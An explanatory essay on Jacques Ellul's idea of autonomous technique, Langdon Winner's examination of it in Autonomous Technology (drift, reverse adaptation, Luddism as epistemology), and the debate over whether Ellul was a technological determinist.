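# Langdon Winner's Autonomous Technology and the debate over Jacques Ellul's thesis

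## What Ellul meant by autonomous technique

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology follows its own course, outside human control. The best-known version comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), who held that the whole body of efficient methods in modern society had come to develop by its own laws, and that politics, economics and morals no longer governed it. The main scholarly study of the idea is *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

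Ellul spent almost his whole life in Bordeaux, where he taught the history and sociology of institutions from 1944 to 1980. According to *Confronting the Technological Society*, a New Atlantis essay marking the anniversary of his main book, two discoveries in the early 1930s shaped nearly everything he wrote. One was Marx, who explained to him why his father was out of work, and the other was Protestant Christianity. The Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940, and he spent the rest of the war farming and helping the Resistance.

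The book came out in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("technique, or the stake of the century"). French reviewers paid it almost no attention, but it found its audience in the United States. According to Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions. The centre and the sociologist Robert Merton then recommended it to the publisher Knopf, which published John Wilkinson's translation in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Elwell also found that the book's citations on Google Scholar rose from 98 in 1989 to 352 in 2020 and have since levelled off.

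### A word wider than "technology"

By technique Ellul meant "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. He added a note to the English translation, *The Technological Society*, to correct the impression its title gives that he meant machines. Technique does include machines, and Ellul thought them the ideal towards which the rest of it tends, but it includes bureaucracies just as much. Elwell divides technique into physical technologies, formal organisations, and the habit of mind that looks for the most efficient means to a goal. Ellul (1964) counts schooling, vocational guidance, propaganda, amusement, sport and medicine as "human techniques".

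On Ellul's account, an ordinary practice becomes technique when explicit procedure replaces custom and knack, and specialists calculate which procedure gets the best result. The New Atlantis illustrates this with standardised testing in American public schools, which needs no equipment beyond a pencil. A test starts out as a way to find out what pupils have learned. Teachers, pupils and officials then have reason to look for better ways of meeting the standard, and they lose sight of what the schooling is for. A system of laws, administrators, test publishers and statisticians grows up around the test, and no single family or teacher has much say over it.

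Some early readers found the concept too broad to be useful. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested this at a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara, where the participants discussed a paper that Ellul had sent. Winner disagrees, pointing out that the English word "technology" has also broadened. Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts, and in 1961 as all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. Everyday usage had become broader still by the 1970s. By this account, *la technique* and "technology" now cover much the same ground, and Winner's one reservation about Ellul's definition concerns the phrase "absolute efficiency".

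Because Ellul counts every efficient method as technique, he must also count the methods people might use to try to restrain the others, such as planning, inspection and regulation. He accepts this consequence, and his case against most proposals for controlling technique depends on it.

### Autonomy

Ellul gives modern technique seven characteristics. He passes quickly over rationality (systems and standards everywhere) and artificiality (the subjugation of nature), because other scholars had already dealt with them. The remaining five are his own contribution:

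- automatism: calculations of efficiency settle which means people adopt;
- self-augmentation: technical advances build on one another and multiply;
- wholeness, or "monism" in the translation: all techniques share a common nature, whatever their uses;
- universalism: technique spreads to every part of the world;
- autonomy: technique forms a closed system with laws of its own.

These are traits of modern technique only. Earlier societies had many tools and methods, but Ellul thinks that several conditions first came together in nineteenth-century Europe. Centuries of scientific knowledge were ready for use, the population was growing, and the economy was both stable and adaptable. Whole societies had formed a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. Perhaps most important, the old groups and taboos had weakened, so ties to families and rural districts no longer kept people from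 leaving for factory work. Autonomy is in this sense a historical condition whose beginning Ellul can roughly date.

Ellul argues that technique drives a society's economy, politics and morals, reversing the common assumption that economic needs, political decisions and moral beliefs steer technical development. He calls technique "the prime mover of all the rest". His clearest example, according to The New Atlantis, is the adoption of automation by industry and the military. Ellul argues that the bare technical possibility prompted it and that economic, political and moral considerations came afterwards, although to an observer it looks like a series of business and political decisions. The example conveys the claim better than it proves it, since a firm that automates because it can will usually also have a cost reason, and it is hard to establish from outside which came first.

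The word "autonomy", meaning self-government, comes from moral and political thought, and Winner uses its history to show how odd it is to call technology autonomous. Kant applied the term to a will that follows laws it gives itself, and contrasted this with "heteronomy", the rule of the will by external laws. An autonomous technology, then, obeys no external law, including the human will that one would expect to govern it. Ellul concludes, "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner describes this as a one-for-one exchange in which people lose whatever freedom technique gains.

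In the last chapter of his book, Ellul considers how people might regain control and finds that the technicians' proposals lead to more technique. Some technicians want new instruments, which Ellul calls "techniques of the second degree", to mediate between human beings and their technical surroundings. The most striking case was the "thinking machines" of the 1950s. Others hope to rediscover a purpose for technical society and subordinate the means to it. But a purpose can govern technical means only if it is stated in terms technicians can use, so they measure human needs numerically and leave out whatever can't be quantified. Ellul attributes appeals to a larger "quantity of soul" to the philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic writer Emmanuel Mounier, and dismisses them as idealism with no effect on events. His argument is strong against anyone who expects a technical fix, but weaker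 against a plain refusal to use some method, since refusing is hardly a technique. For that case he has to rely on his account of how technique grows.

### Self-augmentation

Ellul argues that technique grows out of earlier technique without anyone choosing the growth as a whole. Winner reconstructs the argument in four steps.

1. In every trade and profession people work together to improve their methods, because nearly all of them are convinced that technique is superior to other ways of doing things. Ellul includes scientific research in this common effort, since he believes that science has become an instrument of technique.
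2. Small results accumulate until the next advance asks very little of the person who makes it. Ellul goes so far as to suggest that at this stage "whoever attacked the problem would find the solution". The vision of a Newton no longer decides the matter, and a mass of minor refinements does.
3. Each advance makes others possible, often in fields far from its own. The internal combustion engine opened the way to the automobile and the submarine.
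4. Since one discovery can feed several branches at once, technique as a whole grows by geometric progression. An arithmetic progression adds the same amount each time (2, 4, 6, 8), while a geometric one multiplies by the same amount (2, 4, 8, 16).

Ellul concludes that the preceding technical situation alone determines what comes next. In his account, technical development begins as voluntary effort but comes to closely resemble a chain of cause and effect. Human beings are still necessary, but any trained person will do, and whoever happens to make a discovery is only an "incidental cause".

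The evidence for the second step is that several people often make the same discovery independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, whom Winner sets beside Ellul, collected such cases, including the telegraph, photography and the periodic law of the elements. Kroeber thought that if neither Alexander Graham Bell nor Elisha Gray had produced the telephone in 1876, someone else would have done so within a year or two. These cases are good evidence that inventors are replaceable, but they do not settle why an invention comes when it does. Kroeber attributed the timing to the state of the culture, which includes what people want and will pay for, while Ellul attributed it to the state of technique alone. Either view would lead one to expect simultaneous discovery.

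The fourth step needs more support than the engine example provides. Suppose that each advance leads on average to *r* further ones. After *n* rounds, a single advance will have led to *r*ⁿ new ones in the latest round, a number that grows exponentially if *r* is greater than 1, stays level if *r* equals 1 and shrinks if *r* is smaller. The engine shows that *r* can exceed 1 in a favourable case, but we would need measurements to know whether it does so across all of technique, decade after decade. Ellul was not alone in thinking that it does. Winner quotes Donald Schon, a writer on innovation, who held that science and technology had both grown exponentially for a century or two.

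Winner also puts the whole argument into conditional form, which makes it less mysterious. Technique will expand rapidly if three conditions hold: people everywhere are willing to seek out and use innovations, every technical field has an organised social system for producing them, and there is a stock of existing technical forms to combine and modify. Ellul contends that all three hold in modern societies. The first two concern what people want and how they organise themselves, so the growth of technique depends on human beings, though in Ellul's view it does not depend on anyone's decision about where technique as a whole should go.

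### The ensemble and the single technique

Ellul's thesis concerns the ensemble, meaning all techniques taken together, and he does not claim that nobody can stop or steer a particular technology. He allows that a single technique can run into barriers that impede its progress; "a limitless progress" is open only to the ensemble. He also does not deny that governments choose which research to fund. People operate machines, build roads and print newspapers, and in that everyday sense they govern the techniques they use, though The New Atlantis adds that for Ellul they also adapt to the demands of those techniques as they do so.

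The distinction between the whole ensemble of techniques and its parts changes what would count as evidence. Winner remarks that critics often "refute" Ellul with points that do not address his actual position. The most common counterexamples, inventions that somebody blocked or programmes that a government cancelled, fail in this way, because Ellul would expect such cases and would expect the ensemble to go on growing around them. Ellul's followers, in turn, cannot infer the fate of any one part from the growth of the whole, so anyone who wants to show that a given technology is unstoppable needs a separate argument about that technology.

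Ellul treats individual freedom similarly. In his foreword to the American edition, he grants that individuals act and that they may have an inner sphere of freedom. But he asserts that this freedom is not discernible at the most general level of analysis, and that what individuals do or think has, at present, no influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. A sociologist could accept the first assertion as a remark about scale, since a general analysis leaves out individual detail, and still reject the second, which is a claim about causation.

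Winner traces the move from one to the other back to Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, although Ellul does not mention him in the passage. Durkheim taught that a society is more than the sum of its members and that it contains "social facts", which have their own reality and constrain people. His best-known example was suicide. Each suicide is a private act, yet a country's suicide rate stays fairly steady from year to year, and Durkheim looked for its cause in other facts about the society rather than in individuals' states of mind. Ellul's argument treats the rate of technical progress in the same way. Inventors have their own reasons for what they invent, but the overall rate is caused by the earlier state of technique.

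Winner insists that Ellul, like Durkheim, takes the social fact and the necessity it imposes to be real, not just convenient assumptions for research. A suicide rate would fall if enough people acted differently, and the growth of technique would slow if enough people stopped looking for better methods, so Ellul has to hold that nothing in the thinking of individuals will lead enough of them to do so. He gives readers who do not already share Durkheim's view of society little reason to believe this, and Winner himself asks whether Ellul has assumed the insignificance of individuals that he claims to discover.

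Winner came to these questions through politics. Born in 1944, he took all his degrees in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he studied political theory with Sheldon Wolin and Hanna Pitkin during the student protests of the 1960s. In his preface, he traces his interest in the subject to December 1964, when he heard a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urge students to throw their bodies on the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. The machine was largely the university, for which Winner also had considerable affection. He took the term "autonomous technology" most directly from Ellul's autonomous technique and widened it to cover every view that technology has somehow escaped human control, including those of the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. He found the idea "patently bizarre" on its surface, and he set out to learn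 why so many intelligent people had come to believe it.

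## Winner's examination of the thesis

Winner asks what experience lies behind each report that technology is out of control, and whether the report is in any way valid. He calls this looking for the "rational core" of positions that are sometimes less than rational. He tells readers who want his own verdict that he can give a reasonable answer only for one sub-theme at a time, because some of the problems are more serious than others.

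Winner concedes that the method is one-sided and leaves out much that matters in political and social life. He also concedes that the idea is dangerous, since it has sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies and makes a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed technology for the crimes of the regime he had served. Winner thinks the excuse fails, but wants to know why Speer's European and American readers accepted it so willingly.

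### Three doubtful assumptions

People complain that something is out of control only if they expected to control it. Winner finds this expectation in a very old picture of technology as a slave and its user as a master. He names three beliefs that support this picture: that people know best what they have made, that they have firm control over it, and that it is neutral, so any benefit or harm depends on how they use it. He thinks all three have become doubtful.

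Winner doubts that people understand their technology, because knowledge is specialised. Each expert understands a small segment of the technical world, and most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down. He also doubts that technology is neutral, because tools favour some ends over others. Nobody, he says, would call industrial technology neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. The important question is whether people control technology, and ignorance by itself proves little about that, since a driver can steer a car without understanding the gearbox.

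Winner's most vivid case of lost control comes from the historian Barbara Tuchman. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered the general mobilisation that set Germany's plan for a two-front war in motion. One army corps, out of forty, needed 140 trains for its men and equipment and as many again for its supplies, all running to a fixed timetable. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that it could not be done. Yet Tuchman also found evidence that the army could have halted the plan. Winner rightly remarks that this was no comfort to the Kaiser, but it makes this a case in which Moltke's belief that nobody could stop the system was enough to keep it running, whether or not the belief was correct.

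### Corrections to Ellul, and a defence

Winner thinks Ellul gets several facts about science and technology wrong. Ellul treats science as an instrument of technique, so that the two become a single activity. Winner replies that they now have much in common, but that science is still a way of knowing and technology a kind of practice. Ellul also pictures discovery as steady accumulation, whereas historians of science such as Thomas Kuhn have found periods of conflict and radical changes of direction. Finally, Ellul blurs invention, which happens in a laboratory or workshop, with innovation, which puts an invention to work in society.

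Winner makes these corrections but then plays them down. He says much of the criticism of Ellul is "small potatoes quibbling" about method, because the critics rarely address Ellul's conclusions about technology as a whole. That seems fair for the merging of science with technique, an idea Ellul could give up without much damage to his thesis, but it is less fair for innovation. People decide whether to finance, buy or forbid an invention before it comes into general use, and if anyone can steer technology, this is a likely place to do it.

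One of Winner's own historical examples suggests that the use of an invention depends on the people who have it. Hero of Alexandria developed a primitive steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails. His contemporaries treated the engine as a toy and used the cart to wheel gods on to the stage. Ellul could answer that he is describing only modern societies. But much of his case then rests on how readily modern people put inventions to use, which is a fact about people rather than technology.

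Critics also accuse Ellul of reification (treating an abstraction as a thing) and anthropomorphism (treating a thing as a person), because he writes that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". Winner answers that social scientists also reify "society", "family" and "bureaucracy", and could hardly do otherwise. He accepts the charge of anthropomorphism and uses it to state Ellul's thesis: people have put so much of their lives into methods, machines and organisations that these now seem alive, while the people themselves have become "technomorphic", thinking and acting as their techniques require.

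The answer on reification works only where we can translate the abstraction back into statements about people. "Bureaucracy delays decisions" can be translated, because anyone can find the officials and the forms. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without" would become something like "people who run efficient methods ignore moral objections to them". That claim is often true and sometimes false, but Ellul's wording makes it look like a fact about the nature of technique.

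The answer on anthropomorphism defends one metaphor with another. It may describe well how life in a large organisation feels, but it does not help us find out who decides. Marx, whom Winner credits with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, also wrote of the factory as a mechanical monster, but he insisted that a capitalist stood behind it and profited from it. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, similarly objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse disagree with Marx on this point. As Winner puts their view, the elite has a comfortable seat for the ride but does not steer. They may be right, but they would have to show it by studying elites.

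### Growth on three conditions

Winner's most useful revision of Ellul's thesis makes self-augmentation depend on three conditions. Growth would slow if any of them weakened, and Hero's Alexandria apparently lacked the first, a general willingness to use innovations. Even when all three hold, Winner calls a particular invention virtually but not absolutely inevitable. He takes the reason from the art historian George Kubler, who observed that the conditions for an event do not guarantee it when a person can contemplate an action without committing it.

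The remaining necessity is social, since a scientist who gives up a line of research does not affect the general demand for innovations or the work of other laboratories. Kroeber's examples of simultaneous discovery fit this modest version well. He called inventions "culturally determined", but meant only that the condition of a culture has a definable relation to the making of a particular invention. His evidence covers only inventions that people did make, so it cannot show how many others were equally possible but never appeared.

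If self-augmentation is real, Winner reasons, some of the people caught up in it should have noticed. He calls three famous witnesses.

Werner Heisenberg and other German physicists were prisoners of the Allies in 1945 when they learned that an atom bomb had fallen on Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared he would harm himself. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, because individual scientists are replaceable. Poincaré or Lorentz might have found relativity if Einstein had not, and Fermi or Joliot might have found fission a few years later if Hahn had not. Heisenberg said the worst of it was that it had all been unavoidable.

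Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues could not even choose to suppress their work, because trying to do so would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers.

J. Robert Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 how his feelings about developing the hydrogen bomb had changed. He called the 1949 programme a "tortured thing" and said one could argue against having the weapon at all, but he found the 1951 design "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

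These accounts are good evidence of how scientists saw their position, but much weaker evidence that they saw it correctly. Heisenberg reconstructed the conversation from memory, and everyone in the room had a reason to want the bomb to have been unavoidable. His own estimate also leaves "a few years", which is a long time in a war, and a government still had to pay for a weapon after fission was discovered. Wiener describes a competition in which restraint is useless unless others share it, but the competitors could in principle agree to share it. Oppenheimer's testimony even points the other way, since he says that people could reasonably have refused in 1949 and attributes the end of the argument to the attraction of an elegant solution.

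Winner says in the main text that history offers little evidence of scientists suppressing work for fear of its effects. In a note he adds that successful suppression might never become known, and that he has met scientists who claimed to have stopped research because they feared its military uses. The note deserves more weight than he gives it, because discoveries that people quietly dropped are mostly missing from the record.

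### Drift

So far the argument concerns where new technology comes from. Winner thinks loss of control is easier to see in what happens afterwards, which he calls "drift". Many people develop and apply technologies for narrow reasons, and the results interact to produce an outcome nobody chose.

His clearest case is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile and used it for fishing trips. In the 1960s the herders adopted the machine because it made their work faster, and they could now complete the annual round-up in a single operation. They therefore gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because stampedes strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, so many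 families had to sell their animals and leave herding. Some became wage labourers or were unemployed, a condition unknown in the old culture. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

Each herder who bought a snowmobile chose to do so for an understandable reason, but nobody chose the new class structure. Pelto concluded that neither technology nor culture alone explained the change, since differences between individuals affected who did well. Winner uses the case to distinguish choosing from adapting, since once enough people had snowmobiles, the rest were adjusting to conditions that others had created. The case supports this distinction, but it does not show that nobody could have changed the outcome, because the herders might have agreed on rules for the round-up if they had seen the trouble coming in time.

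Drift is a particular problem for democratic politics. In the usual American theory, people who share an interest organise and press for it. But people often don't discover that a technology has harmed them until the change has taken hold, when they can do little except ask for compensation. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door when the horses have gone.

Winner cites writers from Solon of Athens to Hannah Arendt to show that unforeseen consequences are nothing new. His more original point is that modern societies half want them. The planners of a new technology rarely include safeguards against side effects, because they expect many of these to be good and accept the bad ones as necessary. In this sense unintended consequences are "not *not* intended". An inventor who insisted on knowing every effect of the computer in advance would never have released it. Winner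 calls this pattern "voluntary determinism", in which people commit themselves to following technological drift and call it progress.

The phrase marks a break with Ellul, though it sounds like a contradiction. If the drift depends on a commitment, people could qualify that commitment. Winner says that they could have foreseen and limited many of the damaging effects, such as the rising noise in cities, and that predicting them would not have been very difficult.

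### The technological imperative

Some of the changes a technology brings are more than side effects, because the technology will not work without them. Winner defines technologies as structures whose conditions of operation "demand the restructuring of their environments", and he calls this requirement the technological imperative. Part of it is instrumental, because a device needs other devices, trained people and organisations. Part of it is economic, which he illustrates with heart transplants. Everyone already had a heart, so hearts became a scarce resource only once surgeons could transplant them.

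The reasoning is practical and conditional. If you want a result and have chosen a means to it, you must supply everything the means needs. Winner compares this to having a child, which commits the parents to a long series of further decisions. People seldom know all the requirements when they start, so even a clear-sighted choice may commit them to things they did not foresee. When survival or comfort depends on the technology, its requirements also acquire moral force. In a society that runs on electricity, anyone who opposes the means of supplying it looks stupid or malicious.

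This account seems right about the direction of the pressure, but it exaggerates how much the first choice determines later ones. Winner writes that a society which depends on electricity must build as many power plants as it needs. But that need varies with the price of power, the efficiency of appliances and what people are prepared to switch off. Such an imperative narrows the options of those who have already adopted a technology. It puts much less pressure on a society that has not, except where its government wants to catch up and starts rebuilding its institutions in advance.

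### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses "reverse adaptation" to mean the adjustment of human ends to fit whatever means are available. People normally suppose the opposite, that they begin with an end, choose a means, use it, and judge the result by that end. Reverse adaptation can affect a single person, such as someone who takes a speed-reading course, comes to value reading by the number of words absorbed per minute, and loses the habit of stopping to think. Mars Hill Audio connects the idea with a remark by Robert Merton, who wrote that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how acquires an ultimate value.

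Winner is more interested in large organisations. Their operations are costly and depend on suppliers, customers and regulators outside their control, so their managers have good reason to try to control all three. They may replace market dealings with long-term contracts, gain influence over the bodies that regulate them, or use advertising to create the needs they serve. They may also announce a threat or shortage that justifies further growth, or look for a new mission when the old one is complete.

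Winner's example of a search for a mission is NASA. After its astronauts reached the Moon, the agency proposed a space shuttle, planetary expeditions and colonies on asteroids. The basic argument for each was that the country should not break up such a capable team. Power companies spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis, which Winner calls double reverse adaptation.

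A simpler explanation for cases like these is that managers want to keep their organisations going and cities want the jobs. Winner notes that Seattle and Los Angeles needed their aircraft companies. He would reply that size and interdependence give managers the same incentives whoever they are, so replacing them would change little. That is plausible, but he offers it as a hypothesis. He suggests testing it by finding out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending reflects reverse adaptation, but says that doing so is not his present purpose. He also writes that "the system" seeks, discovers and decides, a habit for which critics blamed Ellul. The NASA case makes more sense with administrators and members of Congress in it, especially since Congress paid for the shuttle but not for the asteroid colonies.

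Reverse adaptation leads Winner to his sharpest disagreement with Ellul. Ellul expected the state eventually to coordinate all techniques from a single centre. Winner thinks that organisations which have learned to control their surroundings would want to resist this and be able to. He therefore expects many large systems, with none fully in charge. This prospect is not comforting, but it leaves more room for conflict, and so for politics, than Ellul allows.

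### Frankenstein's fault

In his last chapter Winner turns to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he thinks the films have badly misrepresented. In the novel, the creature does not escape from the laboratory, because Victor Frankenstein panics after bringing it to life and abandons it there, still harmless and with no idea where it is. It teaches itself to read, and when it meets Victor again it asks for a place among human beings, or at least for a companion. Victor starts to build one but tears it to pieces because he fears the pair would have offspring. The creature kills Victor's bride only after this. On Winner's reading, Victor's fault was to make something powerful and then give no thought to how it would live among people. Winner believes whole societies now treat their technologies this way.

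The comparison is limited because the creature has wishes and can argue for them, while a motorway has none. But it does shift blame to the owners, who remain responsible for a thing they neglect, although they may not be responsible if they have truly lost control of it.

Winner then contrasts two ways of treating technology as a political matter. Most reformers of his time, including environmentalists, consumer advocates and the new profession of technology assessment, held that technology needs legislation. They wanted to predict risks, calculate costs and share both more fairly. Winner holds that technology *is* legislation, because technical arrangements settle how people live and work much as laws do. Americans debated their constitution in 1787, but they have let technology form a second one piece by piece without paying attention. He calls this inattention "somnambulism", a term he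 prefers to "determinism". He doubts that regulation addresses the problem, but he makes a considerable concession when he admits that the reformers, though they organised late, had already influenced major environmental and consumer laws.

Winner is wary of offering remedies. He lists some principles that one might propose, including that non-experts should be able to understand technical systems, that the systems should be easy to change, and that people should prefer those that create less dependence. But existing technologies are already established, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build different ones. He therefore suggests that people deliberately dismantle or disconnect a system for a while to learn what it does to them. He calls this "Luddism as epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, but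 Winner does not advocate smashing them.

A group might agree, for example, to live without cars, television or telephones. Its members would record their discomforts as data, much as a doctor might observe an addict in withdrawal. They would then decide whether to take each device back and on what terms. People who wanted to reform a school, a factory or a public agency could disconnect some of its technical links and study the confusion that followed.

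This would teach them a good deal about their own habits but less about networks. A few households that give up the telephone while everyone else keeps it will discover what isolation is like, not what a society without telephones would be like. Winner thinks the most significant experiment would be to stop repairing technical systems that break down, which requires no direct action. He lists water supply, power and sewers among the things that cities keep extending to prop up failing systems, and it is hard to see how anyone could let those fail and still keep Winner's promise not to endanger life or safety.

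## Is Ellul a technological determinist?

Elwell calls technological determinism "a standard charge of academics" against Ellul. Swer (2014) reports in *Determining technology* that the historian Merritt Roe Smith named three key determinists: Ellul, the historian Lewis Mumford and Winner. Winner, however, had preferred a different word for his own view. Because the label is loose, we need to define it before asking whether it fits Ellul.

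### Two claims under one name

People use "technological determinism" to mean either that technology develops by its own logic, so that each stage largely settles the next, or that technology determines the shape of society. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might think that generals and shareholders choose every new machine but that the machines then determine how everybody lives, or that inventions follow one another in a fixed order but change society very little.

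Winner defines technological determinism only by technology's effect on society. He writes that determinism in its strongest sense depends on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social existence, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of change in society. He found very few thinkers willing to say this outright. One was the anthropologist Leslie White, who divided culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that technology determines the other two. Marx sometimes came close, as when he wrote that the hand mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam mill one with industrial capitalists.

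The usual objection to technological determinism is that nobody can isolate the effects of technology from those of climate, religion, markets and everything else that changes a society. Societies also shape their technologies, so Japanese tools differ from Italian or American ones that do roughly the same job. Voluntarists add that a new device gives people an option but does not compel anyone to take it. Winner grants these difficulties, but he thinks scholars who stop there have avoided the question, because railways, electrification and mass communications plainly did shape modern life.

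Ellul claims that technology determines both its own development and society, but he qualifies the second claim more. In passages that Elwell quotes from *The Technological System*, a later book that appeared in English in 1980, Ellul writes with hardly any qualification that technology "maps its own route" and is "a prime and not a secondary factor". He also calls technology the determining factor in society, but says this "does not mean it is the only factor", because a society consists of people and always contains something unpredictable. Society and the technological system would be the same thing only at an extreme point, and he thought nobody could seriously maintain that we had reached it.

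Ellul also limits the claim to modern times and gives mostly social causes for the rise of modern technique. In Elwell's summary, landowners enclosed the commons and drove villagers into the towns, the bourgeoisie wanted profit, and the state wanted power. Ellul's account therefore requires a period in which society determined technique, which White's scheme does not allow for.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguishes three senses of the term:

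- normative: people let standards such as efficiency take the place of political and moral debate about technology;
- nomological (law-like): given the laws of nature and the state of technology so far, only one future course of social change is possible;
- unintended consequences: technologies have effects that nobody foresaw and nobody can control.

Bimber thinks that only the nomological sense should be called technological determinism. He argues that the normative sense is about people's attitudes, and that an effect can be unforeseen without being determined. *Does Technology Drive History?*, The Frailest Thing's review of the 1994 collection in which his essay appeared, adds that Bimber found a theory of history meeting the nomological standard implausible. Ellul would not be a determinist by this standard, but neither would almost anyone else. Swer objects that hardly anybody has ever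 advocated determinism in that sense, and that Bimber has produced "an analytic tool that no one can use".

The normative sense fits Ellul best. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, are sympathetic to Ellul but still use the word "determinism" for his view, meaning that efficiency has become the primary value of the age. On their reading, people justify new techniques in the name of efficiency, but not every new product is efficient, since technological societies also produce many failures, such as the Betamax video recorder. The unintended-consequences sense fits Ellul less closely and is nearer to Winner's idea of drift.

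The nomological sense of determinism does not fit Ellul's forecasts about society, which he offered as a "probable evolution". But it comes close to fitting his account of self-augmentation, in which the preceding technical situation alone determines what comes next, so a defender can't dismiss the charge of determinism just by appealing to this definition.

### The bicycle and the ensemble

Sociologists who studied how particular technologies developed raised the objection that did most to discredit determinism in science and technology studies. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the bicycle as their main example.

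In the 1870s the leading bicycle design was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous and they could show off on it. Many women and older men saw it as an unsafe machine, and it was nearly impossible to ride in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how groups disagreed about what the object was, and so about what would improve it. Makers tried many designs, including tricycles and high-wheelers with the small wheel in front.

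The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its supporters first offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and thought the tyre ugly, but they accepted it as a way to go faster once riders who used it began to win races. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure", and they say the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle emerged over the years 1879 to 1898. The people involved did not agree on what counted as better, so they could not have seen the straight line of improvement that appears in hindsight.

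The philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes in *Critical Constructivism* that this attention to "actors" freed the study of technology from determinism "and its vaunted imperatives". Ellul's defenders can reply that he was talking about the ensemble of techniques and never denied that people argue over individual ones. Hanks and Hanks make this reply, arguing that progress in any particular area is contingent but belongs to a larger tendency. Swer notices a similar mismatch in the quarrel between determinists and those who regard technology as a neutral tool. Determinists tend to study systems and their opponents tend to study artefacts, so their different conclusions are not surprising.

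The reply is only half successful. The bicycle case doesn't show whether techniques as a whole will go on multiplying, but Ellul also holds that calculations of efficiency determine which means people adopt, which is a claim about individual choices. If the racers and the women in skirts wanted different things from a bicycle, nobody could have calculated which design was most efficient until someone had decided whose wants to consider. A single case can't refute a general tendency, but if there were many such cases, the ensemble of techniques would explain much less about technical change, though it might still explain its pace if not its direction.

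In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner attacked the constructivists for explaining where technologies came from but losing interest in their effects on people. He argued that they studied the groups that took part in a dispute and overlooked those who were excluded. He also argued that they neglected deeper cultural and economic patterns that might lie behind the immediate disputes, and that they declined to judge whether the outcomes were good.

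Constructivists accepted some of this criticism. In *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), Ronald Kline and Pinch conceded that earlier work had paid too little attention to how an artefact reshapes the groups around it. They studied American farm families who jacked up the family car and ran a belt from a wheel to drive a washing machine or a corn sheller. These families were changing what a car was for long after the manufacturers thought they had settled it. The study is a good answer to the complaint about consequences, because it shows people still making choices about a technology after it leaves the factory. It is a weaker answer to Winner's complaint about the people he thought the method missed, since historians can record a group only if it does something noticeable.

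### Efficient at what?

Feenberg's own objection is that Ellul mistook one kind of technology for technology itself. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism* he classes Ellul as a major "substantive theorist", roughly someone who believes that technology brings with it a whole way of life, whatever people use it for. *Transforming Technology* argues that modern technology embodies the values of a particular industrial civilisation, especially those of elites who claim the right to rule because of their technical mastery, and that an industrial civilisation based on other values is possible. If Ellul treats the present values as the nature of technique, he hides that possibility from the people who might want to act on it.

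Elsewhere, Feenberg uses the example of the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, and owners resisted regulation until Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Engineers then designed boilers to the new standard, and eventually nobody thought of the safety features as a loss of efficiency.

Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and someone has to decide what counts as each. Suppose one boiler produces 100 units of energy from a tonne of coal, and another, with thicker walls, produces 90. The thin-walled boiler is more efficient if coal is the only input, but the thick-walled one may be more efficient if we also count the expected cost of explosions. The "absolute efficiency" in Ellul's definition exists only after people have decided what to count, and they can decide differently.

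Feenberg's complaint is also about modern technique, so it would not help Ellul to reply that his account covers only that. A better reply is that redesign usually produces more technique. Safe boilers, for example, need inspectors, pressure tests and standard measurements. Hanks and Hanks make a similar point about acid rain. Power plants caused it, and the response was smokestack scrubbers and emissions trading.

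That would be a strong reply to someone who hoped that redesign would make society less technical. But Feenberg hopes for a technical society with different values, and Ellul would have to show that this difference is unimportant, although it was important to the passengers. Feenberg seems to have the stronger argument on this point, although he has not shown that technique as a whole would grow more slowly.

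### The scholars' defences

Ellul's admirers have had an organisation, the International Jacques Ellul Society, since 2000. It publishes a journal, *The Ellul Forum*, twice a year, and Elwell estimates that it has a few hundred members, mostly academics. Elwell is not a member, and he worked mainly from Ellul's books to avoid depending on earlier interpretations.

Elwell relies heavily on Ellul's foreword to the American edition. In it, Ellul says that if everyone leads a trivial existence and simply adapts to technical change, things will happen as he has described, and "the determinants will be transformed into inevitabilities". Elwell takes this to mean that there is room for human action, and that Ellul thought such action was our only hope of keeping any freedom.

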